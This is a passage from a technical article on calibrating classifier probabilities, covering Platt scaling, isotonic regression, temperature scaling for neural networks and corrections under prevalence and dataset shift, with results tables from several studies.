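| Satellite images (6,435 cases) | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.040 |

On the sonar data, every correction removed about half of the loss. On the satellite images, where the probabilities were already good, the sigmoid raised the loss by more than a quarter.

Kull and colleagues also tested the version with g = h. The three-parameter version was the best or tied for the best in every comparison, but part of its advantage over the ordinary sigmoid comes from using logarithms of the probabilities.

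### How much held-out data the fit needs

Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the cases, but it needs more data than a sigmoid. It starts with the cases sorted by score and gives each its own outcome, 1 or 0, as its value. Wherever a value is at least as high as the next one, it merges the two and gives both their average, and it repeats this until the values rise. If the sorted outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the second and third cases merge at 1/2, the fourth joins them at 1/3, and the last two merge at 1. The result is

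0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1.

With so few cases, the steps mostly reflect chance. New cases that score as high as the last two get a probability of 100%, and if one of these new cases is negative, its log loss is infinite. The steps also give different scores the same probability, which can lower the AUC, according to scikit-learn.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared the sigmoid with isotonic regression on held-out sets of 32 to 8,192 cases, doubling the size each time. They ran ten trials per problem and averaged the squared error over the eight problems. They left out single trees, so this analysis covered nine algorithms. With fewer than about 200 to 1,000 held-out cases, the sigmoid beat isotonic regression for all nine. With 1,000 or more, isotonic regression was always at least as good. The two methods then performed almost identically for boosted trees, boosted stumps and SVMs, because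 the sigmoid already had the right shape, but isotonic regression did better for naive Bayes. scikit-learn's guide bases its rule of thumb of about 1,000 cases on this study.

A short calculation explains why the sigmoid needs so little. Let δ be the difference between the fitted pair (a, b) and the best pair, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives from Platt's fit, summed over n held-out cases. Near the minimum, the expected log loss of a new case exceeds its lowest value by about

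½ · δᵀ(H/n)δ.

If the true curve is a sigmoid, the covariance matrix of δ is approximately the inverse of H. Averaging over possible held-out sets then gives half the trace of (H/n)·H⁻¹, which is the 2 × 2 identity matrix divided by n. Its trace is 2/n, so the expected excess log loss is

½ · 2/n = 1/n.

Each fitted number adds 1/(2n) to the expected log loss, where n is the number of held-out cases. Platt scaling fits two numbers, so it adds 1/n, which is about 0.03 with 32 cases, 0.01 with 100 and 0.001 with 1,000. Akaike's rule gives 2/n because it also counts how much better the fitted pair does on the held-out cases themselves than the best pair does. In the clinical example with probabilities of 95% and 5%, scaling lowered the log loss by 0.07, so 100 held-out cases were ample. Scaling can't improve a classifier that is already calibrated but still adds 1/n to its loss, which is why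 small held-out sets made the well-calibrated models in the 2005 study worse.

If the true curve is not a sigmoid, more data bring the fit closer to the best sigmoid, but a fixed gap remains between that sigmoid and the true curve. Isotonic regression has no such gap when the true curve rises, but its error falls more slowly. When the curve is smooth, that error is roughly proportional to n^(−2/3), so eight times as many cases cut it to about a quarter. The point near 1,000 cases where the two methods' errors cross is an average over eight problems. They cross at fewer cases when the distortion is far from a sigmoid and at more cases when it is close to one.

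### Recent comparisons on tabular data

The classifiers of 2005 are no longer typical, so newer comparisons better show how much Platt scaling helps today. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025), Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues ran 2,184 experiments with seven models on 104 two-class tabular data sets. They compared temperature scaling, which fits only a slope to the logit, with Platt scaling on the logit and with a version that adds a squared-logit term, as unequal variances require.

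| Method | Fitted numbers | Change in Brier score | Change in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | −0.0018 | −0.0142 |
| Platt scaling on the logit | 2 | −0.0026 | −0.0154 |
| Quadratic scaling | 3 | −0.0034 | −0.0181 |
| Isotonic regression | Many | −0.0025 | +0.0909 |

On log loss, quadratic scaling beat every other method by a statistically significant margin, and Platt scaling was statistically tied with temperature scaling. With few held-out cases, all three did about equally well. Isotonic regression improved the Brier score, but its probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 made its log loss much worse. The cases used to fit the calibration methods were not strictly held out, because they had already been used to choose the models' settings and, for most models, to decide when to stop training. The gains were measured on separate test cases.

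A larger comparison, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), evaluated 19 calibration methods for two-class problems. It included 832 experiments on established models such as random forests, boosted trees and logistic regression, and 314 on 11 recent neural networks, several of them pretrained on many tabular datasets. The table shows the average reduction in Brier score and the rank among 20 entries, including the uncalibrated model.

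| Method | Established models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.0036 (1st) | 0.0025 (1st) |
| Beta calibration | 0.0034 (4th) | 0.0025 (3rd) |
| Platt scaling on the logit | 0.0030 (6th) | 0.0025 (2nd) |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 (12th) | 0.0015 (10th) |
| Platt scaling on the probability | 0.0016 (13th) | 0.0005 (14th) |
| No calibration | 0 (18th) | 0 (17th) |
| Platt scaling, then binning | −0.0032 (19th) | −0.0025 (19th) |
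| Ten bins with equal numbers of cases | −0.0044 (20th) | −0.0030 (20th) |

Berta and colleagues averaged how often each two-class method beat the others, including in a small set of image experiments, and Platt scaling on the logit ranked in the top three. The same two-parameter fit applied to the probability ranked in the lower half. Both versions are called Platt scaling, so interpreting a report that it did badly requires knowing which input the researchers used.

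All of these gains are small, and they vary so much between data sets that the 95% intervals around the averages include zero. With the established models, even the best methods beat a randomly chosen competitor only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for the uncalibrated models. These experiments did not include naive Bayes and SVMs, which gained most from calibration in 2005. Current boosted-tree packages usually minimise log loss in training, which probably removes much of the distortion that Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana observed.

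Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested 21 classifiers, from naive Bayes to pretrained networks, with five-fold cross-validation and found a less favourable result for Platt scaling. It reduced log loss by 9.75% on average but improved it in only 49.8% of cases, so the average reflects large gains in a minority of them. Beta calibration reduced log loss by 13.7% and improved it in 67.1% of cases. Venn–Abers prediction had the largest average reduction, 14.2%. It runs isotonic regression twice for each new case, once with the case labelled positive and once negative, and combines the two results.

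Strong models such as CatBoost, a boosted-tree package, seldom gained from calibration in these tests. Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration cases out of the training data, so each calibrated model had learned from fewer cases than the uncalibrated one it was compared with. Their figures therefore combine the effect of calibration with the harm from training on less data. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to set cases aside, but it understates the sigmoid's effect on a given model's scores.

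### What the fit guarantees

Even with unlimited held-out cases, Platt scaling finds only the best sigmoid, which may still be miscalibrated. If the score is a logit, this sigmoid is at least as good as no calibration, because setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the score is a probability, the best sigmoid can be worse than no calibration, as the triangular example showed.

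Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved in *Distribution-free binary classification* that Platt scaling, like any method with a continuous range of outputs, cannot guarantee calibration for every data distribution, even with unlimited held-out data. Only methods that, like binning, sort cases into at most countably many separate groups and give each group one probability can have such a guarantee.

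An artificial example shows why. Suppose that at every score near 2, 80% of cases are positive. Now suppose instead that the score axis is divided into billions of tiny intervals, each with an 80% chance of containing only positive cases and a 20% chance of containing only negative ones. A held-out set of 1,000 cases will almost never have two cases in the same interval, so it looks exactly like a set from the first situation. But a classifier that predicts 80% at a score of 2.0001 is now wrong, because the true frequency there is either 0 or 100%. A prediction of 80% for a bin covering all scores from 1.9 to 2.1 is still right, since the bin averages over millions of intervals.

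Nobody expects real scores to behave like this, and assuming that the true frequency varies smoothly rules it out. But a smooth curve need not be a sigmoid, and it is hard to check how far the true curve is from one. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) found that Platt scaling and temperature scaling are less calibrated than researchers had reported, and that the usual techniques cannot estimate how large the error is. Expected calibration error (ECE), for example, misses errors that cancel within a bin.

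Binning has a calibration error that can be measured, but it needs more data than a sigmoid. With B different probabilities, binning needs on the order of B/ε² held-out cases to reach a calibration error of ε, while a sigmoid needs on the order of 1/ε² to approach its own best fit. Ignoring constant factors, for ten probabilities and an error of 0.05, binning needs 4,000 cases and a sigmoid needs 400. Kumar and colleagues combined the two by fitting a sigmoid or similar curve, then replacing its outputs with averages within bins. This takes on the order of 1/ε² + B cases, or 410 in the example, because the curve has already smoothed out most of the noise. On two sets of images, the combination had a 35% lower calibration error than binning alone.

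Binning reduces discrimination, because all cases in a bin get the same probability. In *CalArena*, the combined method was among the best three of 20 by ECE on both sets of tabular experiments but next to last by Brier score, and on average its Brier score was worse than with no calibration. Equal-count binning showed the same pattern. ECE computed with bins also favours methods that use bins, so its ranking overstates their advantage. The loss may be acceptable to someone who must certify that a stated 80% means 80%, but the unbinned curve is usually better for telling cases apart.

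## Deep neural networks and the single scale factor

The neural networks that Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana tested in 2005 were small and well calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence nearly matched its accuracy. The deep network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues corrected the deep networks with a version of Platt scaling that fits only one number.

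### Temperature scaling

A network that sorts cases into K classes gives each case K logits, z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

With two classes, the softmax probability of one class is the sigmoid of its logit minus the other's. Temperature scaling divides all K logits by the same number T before the softmax. If the logits are 6, 2 and 1, the network gives the first class a probability of 98%, which falls to 82% with T = 2. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, one below 1 raises it, and a very high one brings every class's probability close to 1/K. The class with the highest logit stays the same, so temperature scaling cannot change the accuracy.

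The fit minimises log loss on held-out cases. Writing β for 1/T, the derivative of one case's loss with respect to β is

Σₖ p_k z_k − z_y,

where y is the true class. At the best temperature, the logit of the true class is therefore on average as large as the network's own probabilities imply. The loss is convex in β, so a simple search finds the minimum, and Guo and colleagues needed a fraction of a second. Because the method has no intercept, the average probability of a class need not match how often the class occurs, as it would after an ordinary Platt fit.

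Guo and colleagues trained networks on images and text and fitted each correction on 872 to 25,000 held-out cases. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the networks' confidence on separate test cases. Vector scaling gives each class its own slope and intercept, and matrix scaling makes each new logit a weighted sum of all the old ones.

| Data and network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Isotonic regression |
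|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.255 | 0.050 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | 0.104 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.219 | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-100, LeNet-5 (1998 design) | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.132 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.022 | No convergence | 0.048 |
| Bird species, ResNet-50 | 0.092 | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.211 | 0.052 |
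| Film reviews (two classes), TreeLSTM | 0.066 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

### Why one number did as well as many

On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling fits 1 parameter, vector scaling 200 and matrix scaling 10,100, all on 5,000 held-out images. Each parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log loss, where n is the number of held-out images. That comes to 0.0001 for temperature scaling, 0.02 for vector scaling and about 1 for matrix scaling. This estimate is only rough when there are more parameters than images, but matrix scaling did make ECE worse than no correction at all. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, matrix scaling fits only 110 parameters and did nearly as well as the others.

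The extra parameters also had little to correct, because the logits were too large by roughly the same factor in every class. Vector scaling can scale each class differently, but its fitted weights came out nearly equal, which made it almost equivalent to temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of networks is "intrinsically low dimensional".

### How confidence outgrows accuracy in training

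Suppose that a network classifies every training case correctly. For a given case, let mⱼ be the lead of the true class over class j, which is the difference between their logits. If training multiplies all the logits by c, the loss of this case is

ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(−c·mⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. All the leads are positive, so the loss keeps falling toward zero as c grows, although no prediction changes. On a new case that the network gets wrong, at least one lead is negative, and the loss rises roughly in proportion to c.

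The table shows this for a two-class network that correctly classifies all its training cases and 90% of new ones, and whose logits are the same size for every case.

| Size of the logits | Confidence | Log loss, training cases | Log loss, new cases | ECE, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.413 | 0.17 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.418 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 0.800 | 0.10 |

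As training continues, the network moves down the rows and becomes too confident on new cases. Its accuracy on those cases is 90% in every row. If training ends with logits of 8, dividing them by a temperature of 3.6 returns the network's confidence to its level in the second row.

In real networks, accuracy can improve during this overshoot. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 and reduced the training step size after 250 epochs, or passes through the training data. The log loss and error rate on test images both dropped immediately. The log loss then rose again while the error rate kept falling, from 29% to 27%.

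They also found that ECE grew as they made networks deeper or wider, and that it was higher with batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training. Increasing weight decay, which penalises large weights much as a ridge penalty does, lowered ECE even well past the strength that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues did not claim that these factors cause miscalibration, but the weight decay result fits the explanation above, since penalising large weights limits the size of the logits.

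Durfee, Gupta and Basu (2022), in *Heterogeneous Calibration*, illustrate why the training cases give the wrong scale. In their example, the scores of new cases are normally distributed within each class, with means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 2. The slope for normal scores is the difference between the means divided by the variance, here 2/4, so the scores should be halved. But the network has memorised many of the hard training cases, so in the training data each class's tail is half as wide on the side facing the other class. The best slope for these cases is about 2, so a refit on training data would double the scores instead of halving them.

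### The calibration generalisation gap

Carrell and colleagues put the problem into an inequality:

ECE on new cases ≤ ECE on training cases + |ECE on new cases − ECE on training cases|.

This is true of any classifier, but it becomes informative because of two regularities they observed in networks trained with log loss. First, ECE on the training cases was close to zero throughout training, even while the network still misclassified many of them. This is likely because a network can rescale its own last layer, so, as in logistic regression, refitting on the training data would correct little. Second, the difference in ECE between new and training cases never exceeded the difference in error rate. ECE on new cases is therefore at most about as large as the gap between the two error rates. The two-class example approaches this limit, with an error gap of 0.10 and an ECE that rises to 0.10.

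In tests with several kinds of network on images of cars and trucks, networks trained on the same 500 to 10,000 images in every epoch ended with almost no training errors. Their expected calibration error (ECE) on new images rose in proportion to their error rate. A network trained on fresh images in every epoch kept its ECE at or below about 0.05 over a wide range of error rates, so a high error rate alone does not cause overconfidence.

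This helps reconcile studies that found networks well calibrated in 2005, badly calibrated in 2017 and better calibrated in 2021. More data, stronger data augmentation and smaller models all reduce the gap between training and test error, which leaves less room for miscalibration. Both regularities are empirical, and Carrell and colleagues say that neither holds universally.

The optimiser, the rule that turns the loss gradient into weight updates, also affects the gap. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, studied Muon, which evens out the components of each update. Training then moves less in steep directions of the loss and more in flat ones, though it need not end in a region that is flat overall. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, Muon brought ECE close to zero on the training images, but ECE stayed high on test images.

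Their analysis explains how both can happen. Once the network classifies every training case correctly, the accuracy in every bin is 1, so ECE on the training data is 1 minus the average confidence. Let m be the margin, the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, and let Q be the average of exp(−m) over the training cases. Training ECE then lies between Q/K and (K − 1)Q. Muon produced unusually large margins, which push training ECE close to zero. These margins don't help on new cases the network gets wrong, where larger logits only make it more confident in its mistakes.

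In a larger test, with a 20-layer network and 10,000 training steps, ECE on test images was 0.065 with Muon, 0.061 with the common optimiser AdamW and 0.081 with stochastic gradient descent, so Muon's result was not unusually bad. SAM, an optimiser that does seek flat regions, had the lowest ECE of the four, at 0.020, and the highest accuracy, at 85% compared with 75% to 81% for the others. In the smaller network, SAM was no better calibrated on the training data than plain gradient descent. Morosini and colleagues then added penalties for predictions that change when the image changes slightly, which lowered Muon's test ECE to 0.019 and raised its accuracy by about a percentage point.

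### Stopping early or scaling afterwards

Since confidence overshoots late in training, an obvious remedy is to stop earlier. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that this works for logistic regression with enough features to fit every training case, on data that follow a logistic model. In that setting, gradient descent is calibrated if it stops early but not if it runs to its limit. Stopping early also helps accuracy. It needs only polynomially many cases to come close to the best possible error rate, whereas classifiers that fit every training case need exponentially many.

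Early stopping usually keeps the epoch with the lowest log loss on a validation set of labelled cases outside the training data. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues argue that this epoch is a compromise, like a ridge penalty chosen by log loss, because calibration loss and refinement loss generally reach their minima at different epochs. Here too they recommend training for refinement alone and then using scaling to reduce the calibration loss.

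Refinement loss is hard to measure directly. Berta and colleagues proved that it equals the lowest loss any function of the classifier's output can reach. For a network, temperature scaling comes close to the best such function, so the log loss after scaling is a practical estimate of refinement loss. Their procedure fits a temperature after every epoch and keeps the epoch with the lowest scaled loss, which in image classification tends to be a later one.

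The experiment used two kinds of network, each trained ten times on each of three image sets for 300 epochs, with a tenth of the training images as the validation set. The table shows the average log loss on test images for three rules for choosing the epoch. Every network was temperature-scaled at the end, so the differences come from the choice of epoch.

| Data and network | Lowest log loss | Highest accuracy | Lowest log loss after scaling |
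|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 |

The gain over the usual rule is 3% to 4% on the CIFAR datasets, with almost no gain on the house-number dataset. On CIFAR-100 the rules have nearly the same accuracy, so the lower loss comes from more informative probabilities rather than more correct answers. On CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1%.

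These results don't contradict the proof about logistic regression, because Berta and colleagues also stop training early and disagree only about which measure should decide when. Their theory shows that the data determine whether calibration error or refinement error reaches its minimum first. When most features are about equally informative, as in image classification, calibration error does. When a few good features are mixed with many poor ones, refinement error can reach its minimum first, and the usual stopping rule then trains for too long.

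### Using one validation set twice

This procedure uses the same validation set to choose the epoch and to fit the final temperature. Guo and colleagues also wrote that the set used to tune a network's settings can be reused for calibration. As with the clinical models, these cases are no longer strictly held out.

This effect grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of validation cases. Suppose that 30 networks all have a true accuracy of 80%. On 500 validation cases, chance moves each measured accuracy by about 1.8 points, and the best of 30 independent results would be about 3.7 points too high. A temperature fitted on the same 500 cases would then push average confidence toward about 84%, when accuracy on new cases is 80%. With 5,000 cases, the excess is about 1.2 points. The real effect is usually smaller, because networks trained on the same data tend to get the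 same cases wrong, and successive epochs of one network are even more similar. The ResNet on CIFAR-100 was miscalibrated by more than 16 points, so a temperature fitted on a reused validation set of 5,000 images would still have removed most of the error.

Berta and colleagues tested on tabular data whether the same validation cases can be used both to fit the temperature and to compute the scaled loss. They selected among 30 settings and many epochs, computing the loss either on the whole validation set or by five-fold cross-validation, which tests each temperature on cases that were not used to fit it. Both methods worked equally well, and they suggest this may be because the scaling fits only one number. Selecting by scaled loss showed a clear advantage only on datasets of about 10,000 cases (1,600 of them for validation) or more. Results on smaller datasets were noisy.

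Another problem arises when the validation set is so small or easy that the network gets every case right. The best temperature is then zero, which makes every prediction certain. Berta and colleagues guard against this by averaging the scaled probabilities with equal probabilities for all classes, using weights of n/(n + 1) and 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of validation cases. Platt's softened targets serve the same purpose.

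The optimism returns in full if someone retrains the network on the training and validation cases and then fits the temperature on the validation cases. It also returns with a correction as flexible as matrix scaling. For small validation sets, Berta and colleagues suggest cross-validation, averaging several models or regularizing the calibration method. However the temperature is fitted, ECE looks too low when measured on the cases used to fit it, so measuring ECE requires a separate test set. A sound fit carries over to test data from the same source, as *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports for image classifiers. Different models' confidences then become comparable, so a system can choose between their answers case by case.

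### Where a single factor fails

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every input, and Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, proved that this can leave a large error. They consider data in which some classes overlap, as two dog breeds might look alike in many photographs. In the simplest version, the classes come in pairs, and where a pair overlaps, the correct probabilities are 50% for each of the two classes and zero for all others. The network has fitted every training label by a large margin and gives similar logits to new cases near the training examples, so it is confident in one class of the pair and scores the other much like the unrelated classes.

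A higher temperature takes probability from the favoured class and spreads it over all the others. Consider the case of 100 classes in pairs, where the two classes in each pair overlap completely and all the logits except the highest are equal. The best temperature gives the favoured class 50% and each of the other 99 about 0.5%, for a log loss of 2.99. The correct probabilities would give a loss of 0.69, and equal probabilities for all classes would give 4.61. With K classes, the excess loss over the correct probabilities is ½ ln(K − 1), which grows with the number of classes. The theorem establishes this order of growth more generally, even when T is fitted to the true probabilities.

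The damage depends on which probabilities matter. The favoured class in this example has a confidence of 50% and is right half the time, so the ECE of that confidence is zero. But the probabilities are almost no help to somebody who needs to know which other class is likely. The result also depends on the other logits being about equal, and the damage would be smaller if the network regularly put the similar breed second.

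Chidambaram and Ge's experiments are weaker evidence than their proof. On two overlapping classes with 300 features, they report log losses of 3.73 and 4.30 after temperature scaling. A very high temperature would give every case 50% and a log loss of 0.69, so a well-fitted temperature should not do much worse than that. Their log losses on CIFAR-100 with noisy labels, between 6.4 and 8.0, are also worse than giving every class the same probability. The fit most likely stopped at a poor temperature. They had followed the implementation by Guo and colleagues, and Berta and colleagues later found that the step sizes in common implementations sometimes lead to poor fits. The large advantage Chidambaram and Ge report for Mixup, which trains on blends of images with correspondingly blended labels, is therefore partly due to the poor fit of temperature scaling.

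Labels can also hide disagreement between people. If 60% of people see a cat in a blurred photograph and 40% see a dog, a data set that records only the majority view labels it "cat". Fitting a temperature to such labels rewards assigning 100% probability to "cat". *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this point with CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human judgements for each CIFAR-10 test image. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) keeps the trained network and its logits but fits the correction to the spread of the annotators' answers.

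A single factor also cannot change the weight of one feature relative to another. Durfee and colleagues extend their example with a yes-or-no feature that predicts the class correctly in 75% of cases. The network overestimates how well it already separates the classes, so it gives the feature a weight of about 1.8. A weight of 3.6 would rank new cases better, raising the AUC from 0.83 to 0.85. To correct this, they use a decision tree to split the cases into groups and fit a separate slope and intercept in each, which can change how cases in different groups rank relative to each other.

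### Newer image models

Recent image models often need the opposite correction. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The newer models were more accurate but underconfident. Temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 for ConvNeXt, which had 86.2% accuracy, and from 0.038 to 0.021 for an older Vision Transformer, which had 81.8%. An underconfident model needs a temperature below 1, which corresponds to a slope above 1 in Platt scaling.

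Heavy regularisation in newer training recipes is a plausible cause of underconfidence, as it would act like a ridge penalty that is too strong. Chidambaram and Ge saw underconfidence on real images when they blended four or more images at a time. Carrell and colleagues' bound does not rule this out, because it relies on good calibration on the training data. They observed such calibration in networks trained with ordinary log loss.

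In this comparison, an accuracy-preserving version of isotonic regression and a method based on smooth curves both had lower ECE than temperature scaling for all six models. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, isotonic regression had usually done worse than temperature scaling. On four sets of medical images, with about 800 to 110,000 images each, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation, so an ImageNet result is a poor guide to how well calibrated a model will be after retraining on X-rays.

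Models that match images to text, such as CLIP and SigLIP, are extremely underconfident if their raw similarities are used as logits. These similarities lie between −1 and 1, so with 1,000 classes, even a perfect match against 999 perfect mismatches would get a probability of only 0.7%. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes a small fixed temperature as the straightforward correction. With T = 0.01, a 0.05 difference in similarity becomes a difference of 5 in logits, or odds of about 150 to 1.

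## Data that change after the scale is fitted

Fitting a and b on held-out data relies on the held-out loss being an unbiased estimate of the future loss, which is true only if the held-out cases and the future cases come from the same source. The held-out slope measures how far off the classifier's scores are on that source, not how far off they will be at another hospital, in a later year or with a new camera. For example, the Danish model of ovarian cancer survival needed far more shrinkage abroad than van Houwelingen's formula had predicted.

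### A new share of positives

The mildest change is in how common the positive class is. Suppose a disease becomes rarer, but the patients who have it look the same as before, and so do those who don't. The scores then keep their density f₊(s) among positives and f₋(s) among negatives. If a share π of all cases is positive, Bayes' rule gives the odds at score s as

p/(1 − p) = [π/(1 − π)] · [f₊(s)/f₋(s)].

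When the share changes to π′, only the first factor changes. Taking logarithms gives

new logit = old logit + ln(π′/(1 − π′)) − ln(π/(1 − π)).

If only the class proportions change, the slope stays the same and the intercept moves by the difference between the two prior log odds. For example, a model might be trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, as in a case-control study, and then used where 10% are sick. The intercept moves by ln(1/9) − ln 1 = −2.2. A predicted probability of 80% has odds of 4, which become 4/9, so the corrected probability is 31%. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction because it has no intercept.

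The correction doesn't change an error in the logit, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out, but the resulting error in the probability can grow or shrink. If the logit in the example is too high by 0.5, the model's probability is 87% instead of 80%, and the corrected probability is 42% instead of 31%.

The formula requires the new share of positives. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) estimates the shift from a small labelled sample at the new site. It keeps the slope and chooses b so that the average corrected probability equals the share of positives in the sample. This b also gives the lowest log loss on the sample. With a sample of 100 patients, 10 of them sick, the standard error of b is at least 0.33, so the 31% could plausibly be anything from 19% to 46%.

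In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker estimate the new share without labels. Their procedure takes the training share as its first estimate and corrects the probabilities of all new cases for the current estimate. The average of the corrected probabilities becomes the next estimate, and the steps repeat until the estimate settles. They tested this on simulated data with a neural network trained on 500 cases of each class. The table shows averages over ten runs, with 1,000 new cases for each share.

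| True share | Estimated share | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, estimated share | Accuracy, true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 30% | 33.0% | 88.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |

The estimates recover most of the lost accuracy, but they are too close to 50% when the true share is very low or very high. This error affects the probabilities more than the accuracy. If the share is estimated at 14.7% when it is really 10%, the stated 80% becomes 41% instead of 31%. The method also assumes that the network's probabilities were right for the old share and that nothing else has changed. Unlabelled cases can't confirm either assumption.

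### Changed inputs

A change in the inputs can make a fitted scale wrong even if the risk of every individual case stays the same. In the clinical example with two groups of patients of equal size, the more likely outcome occurred in 95% of one group and 75% of the other, and scaling gave both 85%. If the second group grows to four fifths of the patients, the more likely outcome will occur in 79% of patients overall, but the scale will still give 85%.

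Confidence is usually less well calibrated on blurred or noisy images, because accuracy falls while the logits stay large. The two-class network with logits of 8 and an accuracy of 90% needed a temperature of 3.6. If blur lowers its accuracy to 70% without changing the logits, the scaled confidence remains at 90%. The right temperature would now be 9.4, which can't be estimated from clean held-out images.

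Ovadia, Nado and colleagues measured this effect in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They fitted temperatures on clean validation images and tested the networks on 80 corrupted versions of the test images (16 kinds of distortion at five strengths). They also trained a network to predict clicks on online advertisements and replaced a growing share of its categorical inputs with random values. For comparison, they averaged the predictions of ten separately trained networks without scaling. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for the median corrupted data set and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the sets exceed.

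| Data | | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Ten networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

On images, a temperature fitted on clean data was still better than none, but it left large errors under strong corruption. On the ad clicks it did harm, possibly because the network was slightly underconfident on clean data, so the fit raised its confidence just before the inputs got worse. Averaging helped most on images because networks trained from different random starts tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs, which appropriately lowers the average confidence on those inputs, whereas a single temperature treats clean and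 corrupted images alike. Averaging just five networks gave most of the gain.

### What newer models change

Fitting the temperature on clean images is riskier for newer image models. Many of them are underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature raises their confidence. Corruption also raises confidence relative to accuracy, and the two effects add up. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling increased the ECE of the model EVA by 0.018 at the second-highest strength of corruption and by 0.034 at the highest, compared with no scaling.

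The same pattern appeared without artificial corruption. On ImageNet-V2, 10,000 photographs collected later by the original procedure, ECE before scaling was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original test images for the newer models and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the older ones. Scaling still improved ConvNeXt's calibration on these photographs but worsened EVA's. It worsened both models' calibration on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them.

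Any correction fitted beforehand can fail if the data change enough. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the outputs of 16 pretrained image models and added simulated cloud to satellite and aerial images. On two of their data sets, the ECE of models pretrained on such images rose from 0.023 without cloud to 0.44 under heavy cloud. The ECE of general-purpose image models rose from 0.024 to 0.25. Temperatures fitted on 400 clean images could not offset these increases. A more elaborate classifier based on a Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

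Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found a simple partial remedy. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes, such as mammograms from a different scanner and tissue slides with a different stain. Adding unrelated photographs of textures to the held-out set, about one for every ten images already there, improved calibration after the change on all eight tasks. Temperature scaling with these images did at least as well as a method designed for changed data. The textures presumably raise the fitted temperature, since a network is often confident about images that belong to none of its classes. That would also explain why adding them raised ECE on unchanged data for several tasks. The remedy did not extend to averages of several networks, for which fitting an ordinary temperature to each network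 before averaging worked best after a change.

### Updating the slope and intercept after every outcome

All these corrections stay fixed once the classifier is in use. Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, instead keep updating a and b without changing the classifier. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0, the method computes p = sigmoid(a·s + b) from each new case's logit s, then updates a and b once the outcome y is known.

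The update uses the gradient of the case's log loss, g = (p − y)·(s, 1), and a 2 × 2 matrix M that starts as 100 times the identity matrix:

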